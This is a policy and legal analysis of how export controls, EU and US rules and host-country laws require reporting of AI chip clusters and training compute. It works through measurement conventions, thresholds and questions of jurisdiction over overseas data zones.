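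Tom's Hardware doubts that electricity figures will show how many chips a site holds. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its full rating, and cooling and other equipment add an amount that varies from site to site. Power per chip also varies within the plans of Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives 14 megawatts for about 6,000 GPUs in one phase and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 newer ones in another, or 2.3 and 3.3 kilowatts per chip. To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, an official would also need to know the chip model, and Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose models or serial numbers.

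Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told Malaysian reporters that companies that supply only the building often can't see who ultimately uses the computing power, and that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The trade ministry also had no details of operators' Chinese customers in late November. A company that supplies only the building can report that it houses a large number of chips, but someone else has to identify who is training a model on them.

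### The BIS rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, while the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The rule is an export control meant to restrict what some customers can get. It also gives BIS several streams of information about American chips in data centres abroad, because companies must provide details to obtain a licence or qualify for an exemption.

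Before the rule, Chinese companies that could not import the most advanced American chips could rent time on them in third countries, including in Southeast Asia. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, now requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's speed, and it takes only about 300 chips of the kind assumed for the hall near Riyadh to reach 12 million. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

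The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, whatever the total capacity of the site. An operator with 400 chips exceeds it by renting them all to Chinese companies, while one with 20,000 chips stays below it if it rents only 100 to a Chinese company. An Indian company with no Chinese connections would never trigger this licence by running a 20,000-chip training cluster. BIS also adds up capacity across what it calls linked data centers.

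A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that indirect access counts too. If a Singaporean company rents a data centre's chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre is supplying computing power "for" the Chinese company. A licence application in such a case would have to state who the model is for, which few other filings do.

If a data centre takes on restricted customers and passes the threshold, even long after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving such customers before publication has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". A foreign company that has never exported anything from the United States may therefore have to file with BIS, whichever country's law applies in its data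 centre.

Exporters must also obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its clients, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those clients, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need permission from BIS. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Exporters keep these records in their own files and submit them only if BIS asks.

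Data centres do not need the licence if they supply restricted customers only with "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the exemption depends on an online report to BIS. The report is useful to officials because a cluster used for recommendations could later train a model, and BIS would at least have a record of the exporter's stated purpose.

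A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports under the new § 743.10. If an American cloud company built a data centre in Malaysia with servers from two suppliers, each supplier would report its own shipments, and the cloud company would not have to report the finished cluster. BIS would have to combine the two sets of reports to learn how many chips had arrived, and it still would not know how the company had connected them.

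The monthly reports cover only five countries, which do not include Saudi Arabia or the UAE, although the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) put Saudi Arabia on BIS's general list of countries to which exports of advanced chips needed a licence, and the new rule returns to that approach. BIS will presume approval of applications for Saudi Arabia unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. An exporter would normally have to apply for a licence before sending 20,000 chips to the hall near Riyadh. BIS would learn the destination and intended user from the application, but would receive no further reports unless it made reporting a condition of the licence.

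BIS may also learn about existing clusters through voluntary disclosures. In its explanation of the rule, it claims that an older control already covered data centres where a restricted company was the main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. In BIS's view, companies that read the older control more narrowly should submit a voluntary disclosure, which would reveal the cluster and its main customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". Companies that dispute BIS's reading have little reason to file, so these disclosures are an unreliable source of information.

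Host governments also have a new reason to collect information, because BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. When Malaysia's minister made his announcement, four days before the rule came out, he said his officials were willing to tell their American counterparts about sites with particular GPUs on request. He has since reminded operators that the American rule is already in force. If Malaysia passes its law, BIS might get some of its information from the Malaysian government.

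Following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Only the name has changed. The rule calls even commercial recommender systems "SI tools", though they are not more intelligent than people. A search of recent US regulations for reporting duties may therefore miss documents if it uses only the old terms or only the new ones.

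### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

The most explicit reporting conditions on large Gulf clusters, those attached to US chip export approvals, are also the least public. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department announced that it had authorised Humain and G42, the Abu Dhabi group behind the Digital Embassies framework, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies when the approvals were announced, on 19 November 2025 according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

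At the speed assumed for the chips near Riyadh, 35,000 of them would have a capacity of 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just under the old US threshold for clusters. Even if the 2023 order had applied there, neither company would have had to report a cluster that held its full allotment in one building. The 2025 condition is broader in that it applies to these two buyers whatever the size of their clusters, but it does not cover other owners.

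The announcement does not specify what the companies must report or how often. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy paper that favours more American AI infrastructure in the Gulf, raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports to the region. Publication would help drafters elsewhere, who could copy the terms, and host and guest states, which need to know what a company in a zone has promised to tell Washington. BIS might reasonably withhold details of physical security, but protecting those details is a weak reason to keep the list of reporting topics secret.

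The United States has since given up one source of information on chips sent to the UAE. A rule effective from 10 July 2026 lets UAE government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS expects the whole rule, which also covers other goods, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. Exporters must still keep records, and must make electronic export filings for goods sent under a related exception for trusted recipients. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can presumably look into particular shipments.

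The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the approved recipients. They include G42, Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The supplement contains no reporting condition, and it lists the addresses of G42 and Core42 only as "reserved", so it does not show where their chips are. It is unclear whether the 2025 reporting terms apply to chips that G42 now receives without a licence. They presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under the earlier approval, since the company accepted the terms in return for that approval.

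G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. They were supposed to become American companies by that date or apply again, and a new application would give BIS a chance to ask for regular reports. The approval does not exempt them from end-use controls. If G42 rented Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, it would need the new data-centre licence like any other operator, even though it can import the chips freely.

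Humain's position is different because the July rule covers only the UAE. The National reported in October that both Gulf countries still depend on American approvals for advanced chips, so BIS can attach reporting terms to Humain's future purchases. According to the same article, Humain and Nvidia voluntarily announced the approximate number of GPUs, the power and the expected start dates for their new capacity, which is more than most of the duties above would make public. They did not name the American client due to use 50 of the 84 megawatts, which is the first thing a government concerned with training runs would want to know.

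### The threatened tax on overseas data centres

On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. According to Gulf News, he argued that China would otherwise take them and mentioned unspecified penalties. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials about the plan.

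Trump's threat to tax overseas data centres had not become a rule by 22 November. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that the tax had no rate or timetable by then, and that Trump had not identified the legal power he would use. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the tax would probably need legislation. It also fits poorly with the July rule, which made it easier for eight American companies to put advanced chips in the UAE. Companies with Gulf sites should check for later announcements before planning around either policy.

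If Congress passed such a tax, the tax would probably create a reporting duty, since a company would have to declare a foreign data centre to pay tax on it. The duty would apply because the company is American, so it might cover sites in a data zone that appear in no other filing. The declaration would more likely state the property's value than its FLOP/s, and a company that only rents chips in someone else's building might have nothing to declare.

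## How to measure a cluster and a training run against a threshold

Whether a threshold is in FLOP/s, FLOP or TPP, the calculation can start from the number of chips and the speed of each. The arithmetic is short, but the rules leave open several choices that can determine whether anyone has to report a cluster or training run near a threshold.

### The capacity of one site

To find a cluster's capacity, the owner adds up the peak speeds of all the chips, of any kind, that meet the rule's networking condition. This excludes spares in a storeroom and machines on a slow network.

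A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact and the chip faster. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. The speed assumed for the Blackwell chips near Riyadh, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, is for 16-bit numbers. Those chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits and about four times as fast at 4.

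| Precision | H100s needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Blackwell chips needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 8 bits | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 bits | No 4-bit floating-point mode | 10,000 |

Neither the 2023 order nor the BIS proposal specified the numerical precision for measuring capacity. A site with 70,000 H100s has a capacity of 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is below the old US threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is above it. Its owner could reasonably have argued for either reporting the site or not reporting it.

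Both American texts refer to a "theoretical maximum", which favours the fastest format the hardware supports, but both limit this to capacity for training AI. An owner could argue that 4-bit speeds don't count, because chip makers introduced 4-bit formats mainly for running finished models. Excluding 8-bit speeds is much harder, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for its V3 model in that format in 2024. The better reading of both texts is therefore that the 8-bit figure counts.

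On that reading, the hall near Riyadh, which falls below the old threshold at 16 bits, has a capacity of exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ would have covered the hall. BIS proposed "greater than 10^20", which would have excluded it, though one more chip would have brought it over the threshold. Real chips don't run at such round speeds, but a drafter who leaves out the precision can misjudge a site's capacity by a factor of two or four.

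Advertised speeds that assume sparsity cause a similar error. The BIS proposal excluded such speeds, but the order did not. Nvidia's published 16-bit speed for the H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵, assumes sparsity and is double the figure above. Anyone who copies it from the data sheet will report 50,000 H100s as a 10²⁰ cluster.

The model name on an invoice may not be enough to determine a chip's speed either. Nvidia sold the H100 both as a module for large servers and as a plug-in card, and the original card is about a quarter slower. A site with 110,000 modules has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, while one with the same number of the original cards has about 8.3 × 10¹⁹.

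### Converting TPP into chips and FLOP/s

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 at 16 bits, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so TPP stays the same, which makes it a steadier measure than plain FLOP/s. The result is also consistent with a January export rule in which BIS (2026) gave the H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory, as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

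The November 2026 export rule applies above 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives roughly 760. These figures differ only in rounding.

TPP can be converted to FLOP/s without reference to a particular chip. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The 2023 cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s was about 130 times higher. If the owner measures both at 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the threshold was about 67 times that.

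Newer chips, such as those near Riyadh at 40,000 TPP each, reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's GB300, the version of Blackwell in the Gulf approvals, is faster at 4 bits than its 16-bit speed would suggest, at about 15,000 trillion operations per second. The US definition multiplies speed by bit length and uses the bit length that gives the highest product, which for the GB300 is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000 TPP. Two hundred GB300s would reach the limit, and an operator who used only the 16-bit speed would understate their total by a third.

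TPP also doesn't measure how long chips are used. Suppose one restricted customer rents 800 H100s for a day and another rents 700 for a year. Only the first exceeds 12 million TPP, although the second does more than 300 times as much computing. It is less clear what to count when customers share a pool of chips. A customer may use 500 chips at a time but be able to call on 5,000, and the rule is about "access". Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. Doing the same within a single hall would give the operator a definite number of chips to count.

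### Two ways to estimate a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers choose how to estimate training compute and describe two methods. The first works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the FLOP for each period separately and adds the results. Suppose the company near Riyadh trains on all 20,000 chips for 30 days, then moves 8,000 of them to customer service and trains on the rest for another 60 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, the first period uses 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second 5.4 × 10²⁵. The total is just under 10²⁶, whereas training on all 20,000 chips for 90 days would have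 used about 1.4 × 10²⁶.

The second method works from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

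Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, which would amount to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. The two methods agree only if the chips averaged about 35 per cent of that speed.

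At the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware method would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ for the same model, nearly 50 per cent more than it used. If Meta had left out utilisation, the model would have appeared to pass the American threshold of 10²⁶, although it used less than 40 per cent of that amount.

Utilisation is easy to get wrong because the word has two meanings. Nvidia's monitoring software reports the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. That figure can be close to 100 per cent while the chip performs only a third of the operations it could. In that case, a provider that puts the figure into the formula will report about three times as many operations as the chip performed.

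The methods also differ in what they include. Chip-hours cover everything the machines did, including work lost in a crash and repeated after a restart. They also cover the common practice of recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which the Commission allows providers to leave out. The second formula counts only the operations that training needs in principle, and its result is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their precision, so a provider that trains in 8 bits should use the 8-bit peak speed in the hardware formula.

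One of the Commission's examples shows how far the methods can diverge. Its "Model H" has one billion parameters and used 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation. By the second formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest token count among the other examples. The chips probably ran well below 50 per cent utilisation, or the hours included work that the formula leaves out.

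The second formula can overstate compute if it counts parameters that are inactive for a given token. The Commission offers the formula for some "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so the calculation should count only those active parameters. For example, suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Counting all of them gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both.

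The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and still be within the accepted margin. The guidelines don't require a notice in that case, but the provider must keep monitoring its compute use and notify if the total passes the threshold. A notice must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the provider reached it. Chip-hours come from billing records and the other formula uses the model's design, so a provider near the threshold would do well to calculate both and explain any difference.

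### How long a cluster takes to reach a threshold

The time a run needs to reach a threshold is the threshold in FLOP divided by the product of the cluster's capacity and its utilisation. The figures below assume 35 per cent utilisation, the rate derived from Meta's numbers, and capacity measured at 16-bit precision.

| Cluster | Capacity | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
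| About 760 H100s (12 million TPP) | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 441 days | 12 years |
| The hall near Riyadh | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 6.6 days | 66 days |
| The 2023 US cluster threshold | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.3 days | 13 days |

The date on which a training run crosses the threshold depends heavily on utilisation. The hall near Riyadh needs 66 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, but 46 days at the Commission's 50 per cent. A company that has to report before or shortly after the crossing should therefore use the highest utilisation it thinks it can achieve.

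Much smaller clusters can reach the same totals if they run for longer. About 9,200 H100s running for a year at 35 per cent of peak performance would use 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 920 would use 10²⁵. Developers seldom want to wait a year, since better chips and methods may make the model outdated before it is finished. But a cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would not catch training runs by developers willing to wait.

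### What counts toward a run

The formulas give the compute for one stretch of work, but developers now build a model in several stages. After the first and usually largest stage, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model on selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning another model generated it.

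The European Commission has the most detailed rules about which of this work to include. As a general rule, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute used to produce the original weights counts too.

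The Commission does not require providers to count compute used for evaluations, red-teaming or experiments whose only product is knowledge for the researchers. Providers may also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and of any "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate. A company could train a parent model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then use its outputs to train a smaller one with 8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model would stay below 10²⁵, even though much of its ability came from the parent.

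California's SB 53 has a shorter definition. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It does not mention synthetic data or abandoned runs. The BIS proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training but counted compute separately for each run.

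| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | BIS proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, perhaps as a separate run |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Probably does not count |
| An abandoned run | Excluded if the final model uses nothing from it | Not mentioned | Counts as a run of its own |
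| Evaluation and red-teaming | Excluded | Not mentioned | Probably does not count |

The entries for abandoned runs are partly inference. The European guidelines exclude exploratory work that is useful only for what people learn from it, which describes most failed runs. If a developer stops a run halfway and later continues from a saved copy of the weights, the earlier compute contributed to the final model and should count. Under the BIS proposal, conducting a run above 10²⁶ operations triggered the reporting duty, whether or not the run produced a usable model.

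Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2.5 × 10²⁵ for generating private synthetic data. It also uses 3 × 10²⁵ on a failed run that it discards. In Europe it would report 1.1 × 10²⁶, which excludes the failed run. In California the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ with the synthetic data and 8.5 × 10²⁵ without it, which is too low for the law to apply. A cautious company would include the synthetic data there, since the model could not have learned from it until someone generated it. Under the BIS proposal the company could have claimed that no single run came near 10²⁶.

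The token-based formula needs an adjustment for reinforcement learning, because generating each attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes about six more. A dense model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens of its own attempts would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this stage alone, twice the European threshold. Chips usually run at a lower share of their peak when generating text than in pre-training, so a developer that calculates compute from chip-hours should estimate utilisation separately for this stage.

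The laws also differ on how to count compute when a company modifies someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it. Under a literal reading of California's definition, the two are added together, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Here the cutoff would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company would not become a provider.

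### How the thresholds compare with current clusters and models

The European threshold now covers far more than the few most advanced models. By mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B had already exceeded it almost fourfold. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were on course to exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold, and until it does, a provider can argue that a model just above 10²⁵ is no longer among the most advanced. The provider must still notify first, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold when it judges the argument.

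The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which California and New York use, is closer to the size of the largest training runs, but they now exceed it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released that July. Leading developers rarely publish their own figures, so outsiders mostly have to infer the size of newer runs from the hardware.

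ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) at the end of 2025, but warns that its model's numbers are only illustrative. If a developer of that size put a quarter of its chips on one run for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure for any actual model could be several times higher or lower, because the share of chips and the length of the run are guesses.

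Large sites also now exceed the 2023 cluster threshold. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at data centres with probably Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. That is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or seven times the threshold. Oracle also planned to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent but cancelled the deal in early November. If those were Blackwell chips in one cluster, their capacity would have been two and a half times the threshold.

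BIS's limit of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is low by contrast. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training, and 760 H100s running for a year at 35 per cent would use about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold. The limit is low enough to cover large deployments that only answer users' questions, so an application for a licence under the November rule is weak evidence that anyone is training a large model at the site.

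## How to tell which state's reporting duty reaches a cluster in a zone

To find out which states a company must tell about a cluster in a data zone, work through three steps in order:

1. Name the site owner, the zone operator, the chip owner, the tenant that rents the computing power and the developer that trains the model. Note where each is incorporated, where it has its headquarters and who its ultimate parent is.
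2. Take each reporting rule and find its connecting factor, the fact that ties the duty to a state.
3. Read the zone agreement and the host's law, and check whether either adds a duty or removes one.

Most of the reporting duties in force at the end of 2026 depend on a company, a chip or a market. A zone agreement changes none of those, so its clause on governing law does not settle whether the duties apply.

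Suppose a Saudi company owns a building near Riyadh and an Indian company operates the hub inside it. The Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company owns the hub's 20,000 chips, and a start-up incorporated in Singapore rents them all to train a model that it sells in Europe. The start-up owes the EU a notice because it is the model's provider. A rule with the wording of BIS's 2024 proposal would cover none of these companies. American export rules would still apply to the chips, and if the start-up had a Chinese parent, someone would need a licence before the start-up could use that many. Indian law governs the hub, but India appears to have no general statute that requires compute reporting.

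| Connecting factor | Rule that uses it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Place of incorporation** | BIS's 2024 proposal | Where the chip owner and developer are registered, and whether the local operation is a branch |
| **Headquarters or ultimate parent** | US data-centre licence | Who stands behind each customer |
| **Location of the site** | EU energy reporting | Whose territory the hall stands on |
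| **Origin of the chips** | US export rules | Whether American law covers the chips |
| **Market** | EU AI Act | Where the developer offers the model |

Different rules define a company's nationality differently. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 must become an American company or apply again to keep its licence-free chips, but according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), the rule does not define "American company". June Park, a political economist, told the publication that it could mean moving the headquarters, coming under a US parent or changing the shareholders. If G42 reincorporated in Delaware, a reporting rule with BIS's 2024 wording would cover its clusters in Abu Dhabi as well as those in New York. If it only came under a US parent, it would remain an Emirati company outside that rule, even if BIS accepted it as American for buying chips.

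### Guest law and the guest's own territory

A clause that puts the hall under Indian law determines which country's statutes a court applies, but each statute keeps the limits its legislature set. If India required reports from "data centres in India", the hall near Riyadh would not have to file. The EU's energy rules already work this way. They require member states to collect reports from data centres "in their territory", so a hall near Riyadh under German law would not have to report.

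Real embassies don't count as the sending state's territory either. In *McKeel v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (1983), a case about the hostages taken at the American embassy in Tehran, a US appeals court held that the embassy was not part of the United States under the statute on suing foreign governments.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, is more generous. He expects a hub to let the EU's data protection rules, its Data Act and its AI Act apply "without any complex implementation procedure". A clause choosing the hub's law makes little difference to the AI Act's compute notice, since that duty depends on the European market and would apply whatever law governs the hall. A rule about sites would need more than such a clause to apply as Rauer expects.

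There is a serious argument that an agreement applying the guest state's law to a data zone also brings in statutes limited to the guest's own territory. Much of any country's law is limited in this way, including most of its rules on buildings, workplaces and utilities, so the agreement would bring in little if it left those statutes out. An Indian court might therefore read such an agreement as treating a data hall in the zone as if it stood in India. An express clause to that effect would be much safer, and India would need to back it with an Act of Parliament, since treaties there do not change domestic law by themselves. Without such a clause, the narrower reading, under which these statutes do not reach the hall, is stronger. This is especially so where failure to report carries a penalty, because courts are reluctant to punish people under a statute that does not plainly cover them.

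### The American presumption against extraterritorial reach

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In a leading case, *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American citizen who had worked in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, for a Delaware company sued it for discrimination under the Civil Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover work done abroad, even for an American employer. Congress amended the Act later that year to protect American citizens working abroad for American employers and for foreign companies those employers control.

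In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court refused to apply a securities-fraud provision to shares bought on an Australian exchange. Justice Scalia wrote, "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), courts now first look for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, they identify the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interest it protects, and ask whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States.

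The closest American parallel to a data zone is probably the leased military base. The Supreme Court decided two cases about bases that Britain had leased to the United States for 99 years, with broad powers of control. In *Vermilya-Brown Co. v. Connell* (1948), it held 5–4 that American wage law applied on the Bermuda base, because the statute covered any "possession" of the United States. A year later, in *United States v. Spelar*, it refused to let the family of a man killed in a crash at the Newfoundland airfield sue the government, because the statute allowing such suits excluded claims arising in a "foreign country". The leases were much the same, and the Court decided both cases on the statutes' wording. Congress later narrowed the wage law to exclude most work on foreign bases.

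Bloomberg has suggested, according to EnterpriseAM, that the Saudi hub law could let the United States control the computing power in data embassies and keep it from the Chinese military. If Saudi Arabia agreed to an American-governed hub, the clause on governing law would not be enough to create a US reporting duty there. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on for its 2024 proposal, lets the government obtain information from "any person", but in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) the Supreme Court said that general words such as "any" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. BIS's proposal, as published in the Federal Register, also defines the United States as the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five named territories, so a person working in an American-governed hall near Riyadh would not be "located in the United States".

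A reporting duty on an American company's overseas cluster has a better chance of being upheld, but how much better depends on what a court considers the statute's focus. If the focus is the cluster, the relevant conduct is in Saudi Arabia and the presumption against extraterritoriality blocks the duty. If the focus is supplying information to the American government, the company can comply by sending an email from its American head office, so the duty is domestic. The second reading fits the Defense Production Act better, because the Act is about what American industry can do for national defence, and some of that industry's capacity is abroad.

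A dispute over emails held by Microsoft shows how uncertain a law's reach abroad can be. Federal agents served the company in the United States with a warrant for messages stored on a server in Dublin. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that enforcing the warrant would be extraterritorial, because the statute focused on the privacy of the messages and the intrusion would happen in Ireland. In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. A compute-reporting statute could avoid similar litigation by requiring companies under the state's jurisdiction to report clusters they control, wherever those clusters are located.

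In the United States, a host state's consent is a weak argument for setting aside the presumption against extraterritoriality. Courts use the presumption partly to avoid clashes with foreign law, and Saudi Arabia would have agreed in advance to American law inside the hub. But the Court said in *Morrison* that the presumption applies whether or not there is a risk of conflict. Other countries' courts may give consent more weight, and other legislatures may state a law's reach more plainly. India's Information Technology Act, for example, expressly covers offences committed outside India.

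### Foreign branches and foreign subsidiaries

Under BIS's 2024 proposal, an American company would have reported a cluster that belonged to its Saudi branch, but the proposal's definition of a covered U.S. person did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad. American sanctions rules have used almost the same definition for decades, and lawyers understand it to exclude them. When the government wants to include them, it does so expressly. Its Cuban sanctions cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a 2012 statute extended the Iranian sanctions to foreign subsidiaries. BIS therefore probably left them out deliberately, and a court would probably read the definition that way.

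However, a parent company may have its own reporting duty. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable for the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's polluted chemical plant merely because it owned and supervised the subsidiary. The parent could be liable as an operator if it had run the plant itself. If a Saudi subsidiary owns the 20,000 chips, but engineers employed by its American parent choose the hardware, configure the network and schedule the training runs from California, the parent could plausibly be "developing" the cluster or "conducting" the run under BIS's proposal. That argument is much weaker if the subsidiary's own staff do that work and the parent only approves the budget.

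Two reporting duties on the same cluster can also depend on the nationality of different companies. The subsidiary owns the hardware, but the parent may rent time on it to train a model. A duty to report possession then depends on the subsidiary's nationality, while a duty to report training depends on the parent's. Under the 2024 proposal, a parent that conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to notify BIS even though its Saudi subsidiary owned the chips.

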